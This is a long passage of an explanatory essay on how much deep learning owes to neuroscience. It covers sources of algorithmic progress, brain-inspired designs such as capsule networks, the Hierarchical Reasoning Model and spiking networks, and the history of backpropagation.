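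The switch to the transformer was different because its benefit grew with scale. For a fairly easy target loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer, and for a harder one 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this to the computation used in 2023 and could account for a gain of 3,360-fold:

| Change | Efficiency gain |
| --- | --- |
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 |
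| Balancing network size and data, as in Chinchilla | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | about 2.6 |

This affects how much credit neuroscience should get. Rectified units and divisive normalization are among the better-documented links between neuroscience and machine learning, and the newer versions of both are included in the last row. The largest gain came from a design whose inventors cited no brain research.

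The extrapolation calls for caution because it goes up to 10²³ operations, while the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸. The comparison also starts from an LSTM, which is already a neural network trained by backpropagation, so it doesn't measure the value of either idea.

Some of the algorithmic progress in these estimates is better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using different combinations of public model designs and public text collections from each year from 2019 to 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data improved efficiency 12-fold, and newer designs improved it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than a doubling every year.

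Such a slow rate is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's tenfold guess, though Patel and Han left out reinforcement learning and used at most 10¹⁹ operations. They also warn against dismissing the newer designs, which helped mainly by making very large training runs possible. Small models may also gain more from carefully filtered text, because they have less room for junk. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach looked at contests to train a small language model as fast as possible and found that changes to the network's design contributed most. Contestants all use the same text, so better data could not have helped them.

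### Where the newer methods came from

Most of the techniques that separate current language models from the 2017 transformer came from computer science, statistics and optimisation. Mixture of experts has the clearest link to brain research, though the link is slight.

Tokenisation splits text into the pieces that a model reads. Rico Sennrich and colleagues introduced the usual method to neural translation in 2015 so that programs could handle rare words. They adapted it from a file-compression algorithm that Philip Gage published in 1994. The method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair. In "banana bandana", it first merges "a" and "n" into "an", which appears four times.

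Optimisers come from numerical mathematics. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published the most widely used one, Adam, in 2014. It changes each weight by

Δw = −η × m/√v

where m is a running average of the weight's gradient and v a running average of the gradient's square. If one weight's gradient is steadily 100 and another's is steadily 0.01, m/√v is 1 for both, so both move by the same amount. Kingma and Ba presented Adam as a combination of two earlier optimisers.

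In a mixture of experts, a layer contains many small networks, and a "router" sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed the idea in 1991 because tasks can interfere with each other when a single network learns several of them. Neuroscience played a part in this early work. In a companion paper, Jacobs, Jordan and Barto tested a similar system on recognizing objects and locating them, two jobs that the cortex was thought to handle in separate pathways. Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google revived mixtures of experts for language in 2017 because they wanted to enlarge a network without increasing the computation.

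Training from human feedback owes more to psychology. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described it in its modern form in 2017. People compare two examples of a program's behaviour, and a second network learns to give each one a reward r such that

P(first preferred) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

If two options have rewards of 2 and 1, the model predicts that people will choose the first option 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues credited the formula behind this prediction to a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons and to a rule from the mathematical psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard. They also compared it to chess ratings. Luce and Shepard derived their rule from people's choices, without using brain recordings.

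Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the human judge with a program that tests whether an answer is right. In 2024 Nathan Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI gave this approach its usual name, "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". They described it as a simpler version of earlier methods in which language models learn from their own correct solutions or from the results of running code. Research on animal conditioning contributed to the underlying theory of reinforcement learning, but automatic checking, the new element, came from computer science.

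Reasoning before answering is the technique most obviously modeled on people. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave language models a few worked examples that showed the intermediate steps. This raised the score of their largest model, PaLM, on school mathematics problems from 18% to 57%. They introduced the idea by asking readers to consider how they think when they solve a word problem. The idea needed no psychological research, because anyone who has done arithmetic on paper knows that people work in steps. It is an awkward case for Sutton's argument, because it began with how people think they think but became a way to use more computation.

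### Objections to the lesson

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week. He pointed out that people had built an assumption about images into the convolutional networks Sutton praised, and that choosing a network's design and training data took human ingenuity. One answer is that vision transformers later dropped much of that built-in structure. Protein folding also provides evidence for both sides. AlphaFold 2 succeeded in 2020 with a design that contained a good deal of geometry and biology. Its 2024 successor removed some of the special geometry and simplified the handling of evolutionary data, and was more accurate on many tasks.

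These answers work only in hindsight. In 2012 nobody had enough labelled images to replace convolution with a vision transformer, so built-in knowledge may be the quickest way to make progress for a decade or more. Sutton accepts that it helps in the short term, so his advice is most useful to people who can wait for long-term gains.

If most of the gain came from one design that makes better use of large computers, as Gundlach's results suggest, then computation was not enough, because somebody still had to find that design. This is consistent with Sutton's essay, which recommends methods that scale but doesn't explain how to find them. Brain research could in principle provide a way. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also thinks that ideas are becoming more important again. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his view that 2020 to 2025 was an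 age of scaling and that 2026 begins another age of research.

Sutton doubts that language models are a good example of his lesson. In a 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, Patel asked him about people who cite the essay to justify building ever larger language models. Sutton replied that these models do exploit massive computation, but also build in human knowledge, since people wrote the text they are trained on. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. In his view, a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen, and has no goal that would make one answer better than another.

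Patel objected that a model trained on text could be a good starting point for learning from experience, and that reinforcement learning had already taken such models to gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to planning than to learning about the physical world. He added that researchers could always have started with human knowledge and scaled up later, but in practice they became attached to that knowledge and lost to others.

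So far, the evidence favours Patel on the practical question. The most capable models of late 2026 still start by learning to predict text, and reinforcement learning has added a great deal to that. Sutton could still be right about what comes next, since both men agreed that language models lacked mammals' ability to keep learning throughout life. Sutton also conceded that the bitter lesson describes 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

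Sutton's alternative draws more on animals than language models do. He told Patel that if we understood a squirrel, we would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence. Squirrels interest him because they learn by prediction and by trial and error.

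## What is the case for returning to the brain, and how have brain-modelled systems performed?

In a 2023 paper on NeuroAI, Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from that of a real one. For example, an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees, and an artificial beaver would have to build a dam. Researchers would start with simple animals such as worms and flies and work up to primates.

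Their argument relies on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called abstract thought a new trick, perhaps less than 100,000 years old, that works only because much older skills of perception and movement support it. If he was right, most of the work in building general AI is matching the abilities of animals, and the step from there to human intelligence is much smaller. Brain research would then be a good guide for most of the way, because neuroscientists already have large collections of data on rats, mice and monkeys.

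AI has developed in the opposite order. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, claims that Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, a language model that has never controlled an animal's body. If so, an AI doesn't need a mouse's motor skills to do advanced mathematics, though language models learn from text by people with bodies and may pick up some of that older knowledge second-hand. The argument is stronger for robots, which do need those skills.

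Researchers have begun work on the test. In 2024 Diego Aldarondo and colleagues at Harvard and DeepMind trained a network to move a simulated rat so that it copied the recorded movements of real rats. They used deep reinforcement learning, so existing AI methods produced this artificial animal.

### Three gaps

In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation brought together about 70 researchers and programme managers to discuss what AI could gain from neuroscience. Their report, *NeuroAI and Beyond*, lists three weaknesses in AI that they think scaling alone is unlikely to fix: it can't handle the physical world, it learns in a limited and brittle way, and it uses too much energy and data.

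They complain that AI can pass the bar exam but can't clear a dinner table and wash the dishes. They recommend designing a robot's body and its controller together, though separate teams usually design the two. Most robots are rigid, whereas an animal's tendons store and release energy as it moves, which leaves its nervous system less to do. A human fingertip also has about 240 touch receptors per square centimetre.

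The workshop's case is strongest here, although the gap had begun to narrow before the workshop met. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not seen in training. Later that year it let a newer model learn from its own attempts at tasks such as making espresso, which roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. Both models were built on networks pretrained on images and text, so this progress came from the usual methods rather than from new findings about animals.

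One complaint is that a model stops learning when its training ends, whereas a doctor improves with every patient. The workshop's remedies include fast and slow memory systems, chemical signals that control when and how much to learn, and layered control. One of its examples is the reflex that keeps our gaze steady when we move our heads. The reflex takes about 10 milliseconds, which is too fast to involve the cortex. When someone gets new glasses, the reflex is slightly wrong, and the cerebellum corrects it over hours or days. The corrected setting then moves to a faster circuit, which frees the cerebellum to learn something else.

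AI systems now cope with novelty much better than this complaint suggests. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that the researcher François Chollet began in 2019, measures how well AI handles unfamiliar problems. Its third version consists of games with no stated rules or goal. In December 2026, according to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% under standard conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, but 100% when the surrounding software let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in an earlier model. Once that model could keep its earlier reasoning, it finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

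*NeuroAI and Beyond* dismisses long contexts and searchable documents as workarounds that "simulate memory without implementing learning". It's true that neither changes the model's weights, but if the worry is that AI fails in unfamiliar situations, they solve much of the problem. They may not be enough for a job that takes years to master.

The workshop's further claim that a language model has no internal signal that anything is wrong when it makes something up is too strong. In 2025 Anthropic researchers found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes the model decline to answer by default, along with features for familiar names that switch the circuit off. The model seems to invent some answers when a name is familiar enough to switch off the circuit but the model knows little else about it.

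### Energy and data

*NeuroAI and Beyond* puts the electricity needed to train a leading language model at around 50 gigawatt-hours and the brain's power at roughly 20 watts. In the first 20 years of life, a brain uses

20 W × 24 hours × 365 days × 20 years ≈ 3.5 megawatt-hours

so training the model takes about 14,000 times as much energy as growing up does. In 2023 Zador and colleagues used GPT-3 as their example, at just over 1,000 megawatt-hours, or about 300 times as much.

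This comparison leaves out that each brain serves one person, while millions can share a trained model. Divided among 100 million users, 50 gigawatt-hours is 500 watt-hours each, which a brain uses in 25 hours. Answering questions takes additional energy. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 43 seconds, though long chains of reasoning use far more. So training a brain takes much less energy than training a model, but a trained model may use less energy than a person on some tasks.

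The gap in data is harder to dismiss. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 150,000 times the number of words a child hears by the age of 13, which is under 100 million. Children also learn by looking and touching, and evolution gives them a head start. The workshop proposes imitating that head start by replacing random starting weights with weights generated from a compact set of rules, much as a genome directs the growth of a brain. This is a sensible target for brain research, though nobody has shown that it works for a large model.

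### Theories of the neocortex

Several groups have built AI systems from theories of the neocortex. Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot and later co-authored Zador's 2023 paper, co-founded Numenta in 2005 to do this. Its method, hierarchical temporal memory, learns sequences. A typical network has 2,048 columns of cells, and each input activates only 40 of them. Two random inputs therefore share about 0.8 active columns on average (40 × 40 / 2,048), so the network rarely confuses them.

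Each column contains several cells, and which of them fires depends on the context. Suppose the network has learned the sequences ABCD and XBCY. The letter C activates the same columns in both, but different cells within them, because different cells were active before it. One set of cells then predicts D and the other predicts Y. The network learns by a local rule similar to Hebb's, so it needs no backpropagation and can keep learning indefinitely.

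Numenta's best results came from spotting unusual events in streams of data, such as a machine failure. In 2017 its program scored 70.1 out of 100 on a test Numenta had designed for this task, just ahead of a rival with 69.9. Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh later argued that this test and other popular ones in the field were flawed. The method never became competitive in vision or language, and Numenta moved on to making ordinary deep networks run faster by keeping most of their weights or activations at zero.

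Hawkins's newer theory is that each column of the cortex learns complete models of objects by tracking where its input comes from as the body moves. A fingertip moving over a mug can identify it from a series of touches, and several fingertips can do so faster by "voting". The Thousand Brains Project, which began at Numenta in 2024 with money from the Gates Foundation, is turning this theory into a system called Monty. In 2025 the team reported that Monty, using very little computation, could learn 77 simulated household objects one after another without forgetting the earlier ones, which ordinary networks are bad at. But 77 objects is a small test, and the team called Monty's development "nascent".

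Dileep George, another of Numenta's founders, left to start Vicarious in 2010. In 2017 he and his colleagues published the recursive cortical network, which reads the distorted letters in CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated programs. The network builds letters from fragments of contour and links neighbouring fragments so that a line stays continuous when it bends, much as connections within the visual cortex are thought to do. It represents outlines separately from surfaces. A forward pass produces candidate letters, and a backward pass then finds the combination that best explains the whole image, so the network can separate overlapping letters.

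The network solved 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHAs, and a CAPTCHA counts as broken if a program can solve it 1% of the time. It learned from a few clean examples of each letter, while a leading convolutional network had needed a training set about 50,000 times larger. This is probably the best result from any of these systems. But the network was specialized for shapes with clear outlines, and it didn't lead to a general vision system. Vicarious turned to industrial robots, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought it in 2022.

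Geoffrey Hinton, who invented capsule networks, disliked the pooling that convolutional networks inherited from the neocognitron because it discards the exact positions of features. A capsule is a group of units whose joint output represents whether a part is present, where it is and how it is turned. Hinton compared capsules to minicolumns, which are narrow stacks of neurons in the cortex.

Each capsule predicts the pose of the larger object it might belong to. If an eye implies a face tilted by 20 degrees and a mouth implies one tilted by 22 degrees, they probably belong to the same face. If the mouth implies 90 degrees, they probably don't. The network starts with equal connections and repeatedly strengthens those whose predictions agree:

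new bᵢⱼ = old bᵢⱼ + pᵢⱼ · vⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is part i's prediction for object j, vⱼ is the current combined estimate for that object, and softmax turns the scores b into connection strengths.

Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton reported in 2017 that a capsule network misread only 0.25% of handwritten digits. Its error rate on overlapping pairs of digits was 5.2%, compared with 8.1% for a convolutional network. It did much worse than the best networks of the time on ordinary colour photographs. In 2019 Inyoung Paik and colleagues found that several methods for strengthening connections by agreement did no better than setting the connections equally or at random. Few people work on capsule networks now.

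### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The brain-inspired system with the most attention in recent years came from Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, started from the observation that higher areas of the cortex work on slower timescales than lower ones. Their model has a fast network for detailed computation and a slow one for planning:

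fast state: z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), at every step
slow state: z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once every T steps

where x is the puzzle. If T is 2, the fast network updates twice, then the slow one updates once, and the cycle repeats. The slow state stays fixed while the fast network settles on a partial answer, and its next update gives the fast network a new starting point. The program reads the answer from the slow state, then feeds both states back in and tries to improve the answer, up to 16 times. The two networks are themselves small transformers.

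Wang and colleagues also drew on the brain for their training method. Backpropagation through every step of a long computation requires storing all the steps, which they considered biologically implausible, so their method sends the error back only through the last update of each network.

The model, which has 27 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 puzzles, scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's far larger o3-mini-high. Each task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The model also solved 55% of a set of extremely hard sudokus and 74.5% of a set of large mazes, while the language models in the comparison solved none.

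As further evidence, Wang and colleagues compared the model with the mouse cortex. They measured how many independent directions a network's activity varies in, using the formula

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance in one direction. Equal variance in four directions gives 4, and variance in only one gives 1. In mice this number rises from sensory areas to higher ones, by a factor of about 2.25. In the trained model it was 30 for the fast network and 90 for the slow one, a factor of about 3. In an untrained copy it was about the same for both. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that this evidence was only correlational. It is also weak, because a model and a brain have many properties one could compare, and some will match by chance.

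ARC Prize, which runs the test, then examined the model in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. It confirmed that the model works, with scores of 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. But when the team replaced the fast and slow networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score fell by only about five percentage points. Even this small difference may have come from the original design's extra computation.

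Most of the performance came from feeding the answer back for improvement. One round of this raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Wang and colleagues said that brain rhythms also inspired part of this process, the training after each pass. However, ARC Prize points out that the 2018 Universal Transformer already combined repeated refinement with a learned decision about when to stop.

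The model was also less general than it looked. It learns a code for each puzzle during training instead of taking the puzzle's example grids as input alongside the new grid, so it can't attempt a puzzle it hasn't trained on. It trains on the examples for each test puzzle, but not on the answers. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, count about 449 million parameters in these codes, on top of the 27 million in the networks.

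Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, went on to build a better model without the biology. The Tiny Recursive Model uses one network with only two layers. It keeps two states, but explains them as a current answer and some working notes. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2 with 7 million parameters, not counting puzzle codes. Jolicoeur-Martineau also restored or removed single features and measured the effect on the hard sudokus:

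| Model | Sudokus solved |
| --- | --- |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 55.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 87.4% |
| With separate fast and slow networks | 82.4% |
| With seven states instead of two | 77.6% |
| With one state | 71.9% |
| With attention, as in the original | 74.7% |
| With the error sent back only through the last updates | 56.5% |

The feature that Wang and colleagues had defended as more like the brain hurt performance the most. Nearly all of the improvement on this test came from sending the error back through a whole cycle, which they had called implausible for a brain.

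One part of the brain analogy, the use of different timescales, has done better. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) merged the two states into one but let different parts of it change at different speeds. Their model solved 91.2% of the sudokus, compared with 81.9% when every part changed at the same moderate speed, so a range of timescales does help. But engineers had built networks with several timescales long before the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, and Glass and colleagues attribute the benefit to reduced overfitting. On the ARC tests, their model scored 50.0% and 8.3%.

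An ordinary transformer can match the two earlier models. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small one from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. All kinds of systems have since scored much higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro passed 90% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2025. On ARC-AGI-2, the winning score in the annual contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

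### Spiking networks

Spiking networks copy the way neurons communicate. A unit adds up its input over time and sends a brief pulse when the total reaches a threshold. It sends nothing between pulses, so a suitable chip can save energy by staying idle. Zador and colleagues wrote that recent hardware had made such computation orders of magnitude faster and more efficient.

The gains for language models are smaller so far. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues ran a model with 370 million parameters on Intel's Loihi 2, a chip designed for spiking networks. It produced text up to three times as fast as transformers on a small graphics chip, using half the energy. Later that year, a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain, with versions of 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. The smaller one kept roughly 90% of the performance of the ordinary transformer it was based on and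 started responding to extremely long texts over 100 times faster. This is the most impressive recent result, but the speed came mostly from a form of attention that needs less computation. The team also ran the model on graphics chips, where the pulses save little, and converted an existing transformer rather than training a spiking network from scratch.

### Did they lack money and computing power?

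Advocates reply that these systems never had a fair chance. *NeuroAI and Beyond* points out that nearly all investment goes into transformers running on graphics chips, while academic groups can't afford to build specialized chips or test their ideas at a realistic scale. The Thousand Brains Project started with a few million dollars, whereas training a leading language model costs hundreds of millions.

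Lack of money explains less of the brain-modelled systems' limited success than it might seem to. Vicarious raised over $100 million from backers including Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg, and Hinton developed capsules at Google. Successful designs also tended to show their value on little hardware. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest was trained on two graphics cards, and the first transformer on eight.

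Those designs did suit the available chips, though, and the argument about hardware is stronger. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard at Google used capsule networks as their main example of an idea that existing chips and software handle badly. Researchers could run a small capsule network, but scaling one up was slow and awkward. An idea like this could fail without anyone learning whether it would have worked on different hardware.

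To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare a brain-inspired design with a standard one given the same data, computation and care in tuning, then remove the brain-inspired feature and measure any loss in performance. The test must also be large enough to be informative. Neri and colleagues added an extra timescale to each of three puzzle-solving models and found no consistent benefit. But they had only one graphics chip, and all versions failed on almost every puzzle, so the result is very weak evidence. They propose repeating the comparison with a baseline that can solve a useful share of the puzzles, several runs of each model, and success criteria fixed in advance.

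The most informative evidence would come from comparing brain-inspired and standard designs at several sizes, as in the study that showed the transformer's advantage over older networks growing with computation. That study's largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations, less than an hour's work for one modern data-centre chip, so an academic group could afford to repeat it with a brain-inspired design. For designs that need special hardware, researchers could count operations or energy instead of hours. If the brain-inspired design needed a shrinking fraction of the standard one's computation to match its performance as both grew, companies would have a strong reason to pay for a larger version.

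## Would deep learning have arisen without the brain as a model?

Systems modelled closely on the brain have mostly done no better than ordinary ones, but deep learning may still have needed the brain to get started. If several people reached the same ideas without drawing on the brain, those ideas would almost certainly have arisen anyway, and the time between the discoveries suggests how long the delay would have been.

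Many people can find the same formula independently, which suggests that the formulas behind deep learning could have arisen without the brain as a model. This is weaker evidence that the whole field would have arisen, because deep learning also needed people to combine several formulas and keep working on them through years of poor results, and that happened only once.

The answer also depends on what knowledge we suppose was missing. Even without neuroscience, people would know that humans can learn. So suppose only that nobody had described the brain as a mass of simple cells that learn by changing their connections. Would engineers still have trained networks with many layers by gradient descent, as they did so successfully in 2012?

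### Weights without synapses

Zador credits neuroscience with the idea that a network learns by adjusting its connections. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, traces the idea to the method of least squares, which Adrien-Marie Legendre published in 1805. The method multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses the weights that minimize the squared errors. A network with a single layer of linear units does the same. Schmidhuber calls this the first neural network, which is a stretch, since nobody at the time thought of it as a network. But it shows that the idea of adjustable weights didn't have to come from synapses.

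Widrow and Hoff's least-mean-squares (LMS) rule adjusts such weights after every example. Their first machine was a box with 16 switches for entering a pattern, a voltmeter that showed the error, and knobs for changing the weights by hand. They named it Adaline, for "adaptive linear neuron", but Liu's *backstory of backpropagation* quotes Widrow as saying, "What I was trying to do was to not model nature." Widrow recalled arguing with Rosenblatt, who insisted on a random first layer because he thought the retina was wired that way, and advising him to leave it out. Engineers had plenty of reasons to invent the LMS rule without neurons. According to Stanford Magazine's *trailblazer of computers that learn*, it later tuned telephone modems and mobile phones and removed noise from data in the search for oil.

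LMS could train only one layer. Widrow and Hoff spent years trying to train two, but they used all-or-none units, which ruled out gradient descent.

### Flight paths and rounding errors

Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson had the missing method by the early 1960s. They were working on control theory, which engineers use to steer aircraft and rockets. A craft's state x at each moment depends on its previous state and on the control u:

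xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ)

Suppose a craft loses 10% of its speed every second, and each push of the engine adds to its speed. A push in the last second adds its full amount to the final speed, a push one second earlier adds 0.9 of its amount, and a push one second before that adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Each factor is 0.9 times the factor for the following second, so a single backward pass gives them all. Backpropagation is the same procedure with layers in place of seconds and weights in place of pushes. Dreyfus (1990), in *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure*, showed that training a network is a standard control problem if one joins all the training examples into a single large network.

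But Dreyfus wrote this four years after backpropagation became famous. Control engineers usually knew the equations of motion already and wanted the best controls for one flight, so they had little reason to fit a flexible function to thousands of examples. One episode also suggests that control theory does not lead "almost inexorably" to backpropagation, as Liu thinks it does. In about 1971 Paul Werbos, a Harvard student, proposed using the method to train a multilayer perceptron. Werbos recalled that Larry Ho, a member of his committee who had written a well-known textbook on optimal control with Bryson, was very sceptical that it would work.

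In 1970, while trying to work out how rounding errors at each step of a long calculation affect the final result, Linnainmaa thought of computing all these effects in one backward sweep. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, writes that Linnainmaa did not promote the method as an efficient way to get gradients, and that there was little response until the late 1980s. Others found the same method while modelling chemical processes, designing electronic circuits and improving compilers. Yet in 1982 the optimization expert Phil Wolfe was still correcting a common belief that computing a gradient for n variables takes about n + 1 times as much computation as the function itself, and he put the usual ratio at 1.5.

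Weather forecasters came closer to deep learning than any of these groups. They used the backward method to fit a model's estimate of the current state of the atmosphere to many measurements. But the equations in their models came from physics, so they didn't need a function that could learn almost anything.

### Deep models without neurons

Alexey Ivakhnenko, who worked on control systems in Kiev, did have a general-purpose function. Schmidhuber credits him and Valentin Lapa with the first working method for training networks of any depth, in 1965. In the version that Ivakhnenko (1971), in *Polynomial Theory of Complex Systems*, described, each unit takes two inputs and computes

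y = a + bx₁ + cx₂ + dx₁² + ex₂² + fx₁x₂

The program finds the six coefficients by least squares. It builds units from many pairs of inputs, tests them on data not used for fitting, and keeps the best. Their outputs become the inputs to the next layer. Each layer can double the highest power in the formula, so six layers can reach the 64th power. Ivakhnenko used the method to model the British economy.

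His main analogy was plant breeding, in which a farmer sows many seeds, keeps the best plants, crosses them and starts again. But he also called his system a perceptron, which Rosenblatt (1961) had described as "first and foremost a brain model". So the brain had some influence on this route, although regression and plant breeding could probably have led to it on their own. The system's weakness was that it finished each layer before starting the next, so later layers couldn't improve earlier ones. It also scales badly to images, because even a small image of 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs of inputs to try.

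Statisticians developed projection pursuit without any help from neuroscience. In 1974 Jerome Friedman and John Tukey published a program that searches data with many variables for revealing directions to view it from. In 1981 Friedman and Werner Stuetzle turned the idea into a method of prediction:

y = g₁(w₁·x) + g₂(w₂·x) + …

Each w·x is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each g is a smooth curve fitted to the data. The model is a network with one hidden layer that learns its activation functions as well as its weights. A single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or, but this model can do so with one term, (x₁ − x₂)², which is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise.

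Friedman and Stuetzle added terms one at a time and did not stack them in layers. Statisticians also tended to keep models small to avoid overfitting. This caution might have delayed deep learning for a long time. When Terrence Sejnowski trained a network to read English aloud in the mid-1980s, people told him that it couldn't generalize with 18,629 weights, but it did. Hinton later answered this worry by pointing to the brain. A person has about 10¹⁴ synapses and lives for about 10⁹ seconds, or about 100,000 synapses for every second of experience.

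### Priority and influence

Schmidhuber's histories bring most of these predecessors together. He admits that he is writing about a field he helped to shape, and he has often complained about the credit that others receive. When Hinton won the 2019 Honda Prize, Schmidhuber objected that it credited Hinton with other people's inventions. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reports Hinton's reply that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation. He claimed only to have clearly demonstrated that it could learn interesting internal representations, and said that this demonstration made it popular. Rumelhart similarly said that nobody had really done anything with his predecessors' versions.

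Liu writes that Linnainmaa has "priority but no paternity", which seems fair. Schmidhuber is right about who came first, so the mathematics did not depend on the brain. But most of those early discoveries had little effect on later neural-network research. Schmidhuber also acknowledges that the brain inspired some of that research. His *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) begins with Hubel and Wiesel.

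### The people who kept going

The strongest argument that deep learning needed the brain is about motivation. In the 1990s many researchers switched to support vector machines, which separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Unlike a neural network, a support vector machine can't get stuck in a poor local solution during training. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* quotes Hinton's recollection that these machines beat backpropagation at reading handwritten digits and that the machine-learning community then "really lost interest" in backpropagation. In 1995 Vladimir Vapnik, who had helped to invent support vector machines, bet a colleague a dinner that by 2005 nobody in their right mind would still use neural networks like those of 1995. He lost, partly because of the work of LeCun, who had witnessed the bet.

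In 2019, Hinton told Nicholas Thompson of Wired that he had persisted because he could see no other way for the brain to work than by learning the strengths of its connections. At a panel recorded by CBMM (2023), an MIT centre that studies brains and machines, he said "it's because of neuroscience, that people explored neural nets at all". He also said that dropout came from thinking about neurons that sometimes fail to fire. He had explained its origin differently before, so he may remember what drove him more reliably than how he arrived at particular inventions.

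The others had somewhat different motives. LeCun has often said he first read about perceptrons as a student, in a book of debates between the psychologist Jean Piaget and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Bengio has said he was attracted by the hope that a few simple principles could explain both human and machine intelligence. These motives have as much to do with psychology as with neuroscience.

Money also came from people who wanted to understand the mind. Stanford Report's *The cognitive research behind AI’s rise* (2024) describes how US government funding for cognitive research unexpectedly helped produce today's AI. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began its Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception programme. Hinton led it, LeCun and Bengio took part, and its meetings brought together computer scientists, neuroscientists and psychologists. Two years later, Hinton and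 two colleagues published the paper on deep belief nets that revived interest in deep networks. Funders interested only in performance on standard tests would have had little reason to support neural networks in 2004.

People still move between neuroscience and machine learning, but the fields have grown apart. David Sussillo has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs and also has a post at Stanford. The Transmitter introduced its 2026 interview with him as mapping the two fields' "divergent paths". An essay in the same publication links the split to the transformer, which replaced recurrent networks that had seemed promising partly because they resembled the brain. Hassabis told the MIT panel that he had noticed the divergence four or five years earlier, when scaling laws began to hold.

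### When the brain got in the way

The brain was weaker evidence than Hinton's confidence suggests, because it proves that some network of cells can learn, but not that an artificial network trained by backpropagation can. Ideas about neurons also hindered backpropagation. In the early 1970s Werbos told Marvin Minsky that he could train multilayer networks if the units had smooth outputs. He brought recordings of real neurons, which showed volleys of impulses that varied in strength. By Werbos's account, Minsky replied that everybody knew a neuron produces only ones and zeros, and that nobody would believe two non-biologists who said otherwise.

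Hinton also resisted backpropagation. When Rumelhart showed it to him in 1982, Hinton argued that it would get stuck in poor solutions, and he spent more than a year on Boltzmann machines, which he thought were how the brain works. His research group thought it unrealistic for neurons to send each other real numbers, so when he finally asked for a volunteer to program backpropagation, nobody came forward, and he wrote the program himself in a weekend.

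The all-or-none neuron can't fully explain the delay, since Rosenblatt had analysed perceptrons with continuous outputs by 1962. Liu's first guess is that the delay was bad luck. Still, the people who believed most strongly in the brain as a model took years to accept the method that made their networks work.

### Birds and aeroplanes

LeCun has compared AI with flight, where birds showed what was possible but copying them closely did not work. In 1890 the French engineer Clément Ader built a steam-powered machine with wings like a bat's, but it barely left the ground and did not lead to a practical aircraft. George Cayley had found a better approach in 1799. A bird's wing provides both lift and propulsion, but Cayley used the wing only for lift and a separate mechanism for propulsion.

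The Wright brothers show how hard it is to judge what inventors took from nature. In 1941 Orville wrote that he couldn't think of anything they had first learned from birds, which had only inspired them. But in 1900 Wilbur had written that buzzards seemed to regain their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers' aeroplane steered by twisting its wings. Other designers soon replaced the twisting with hinged flaps.

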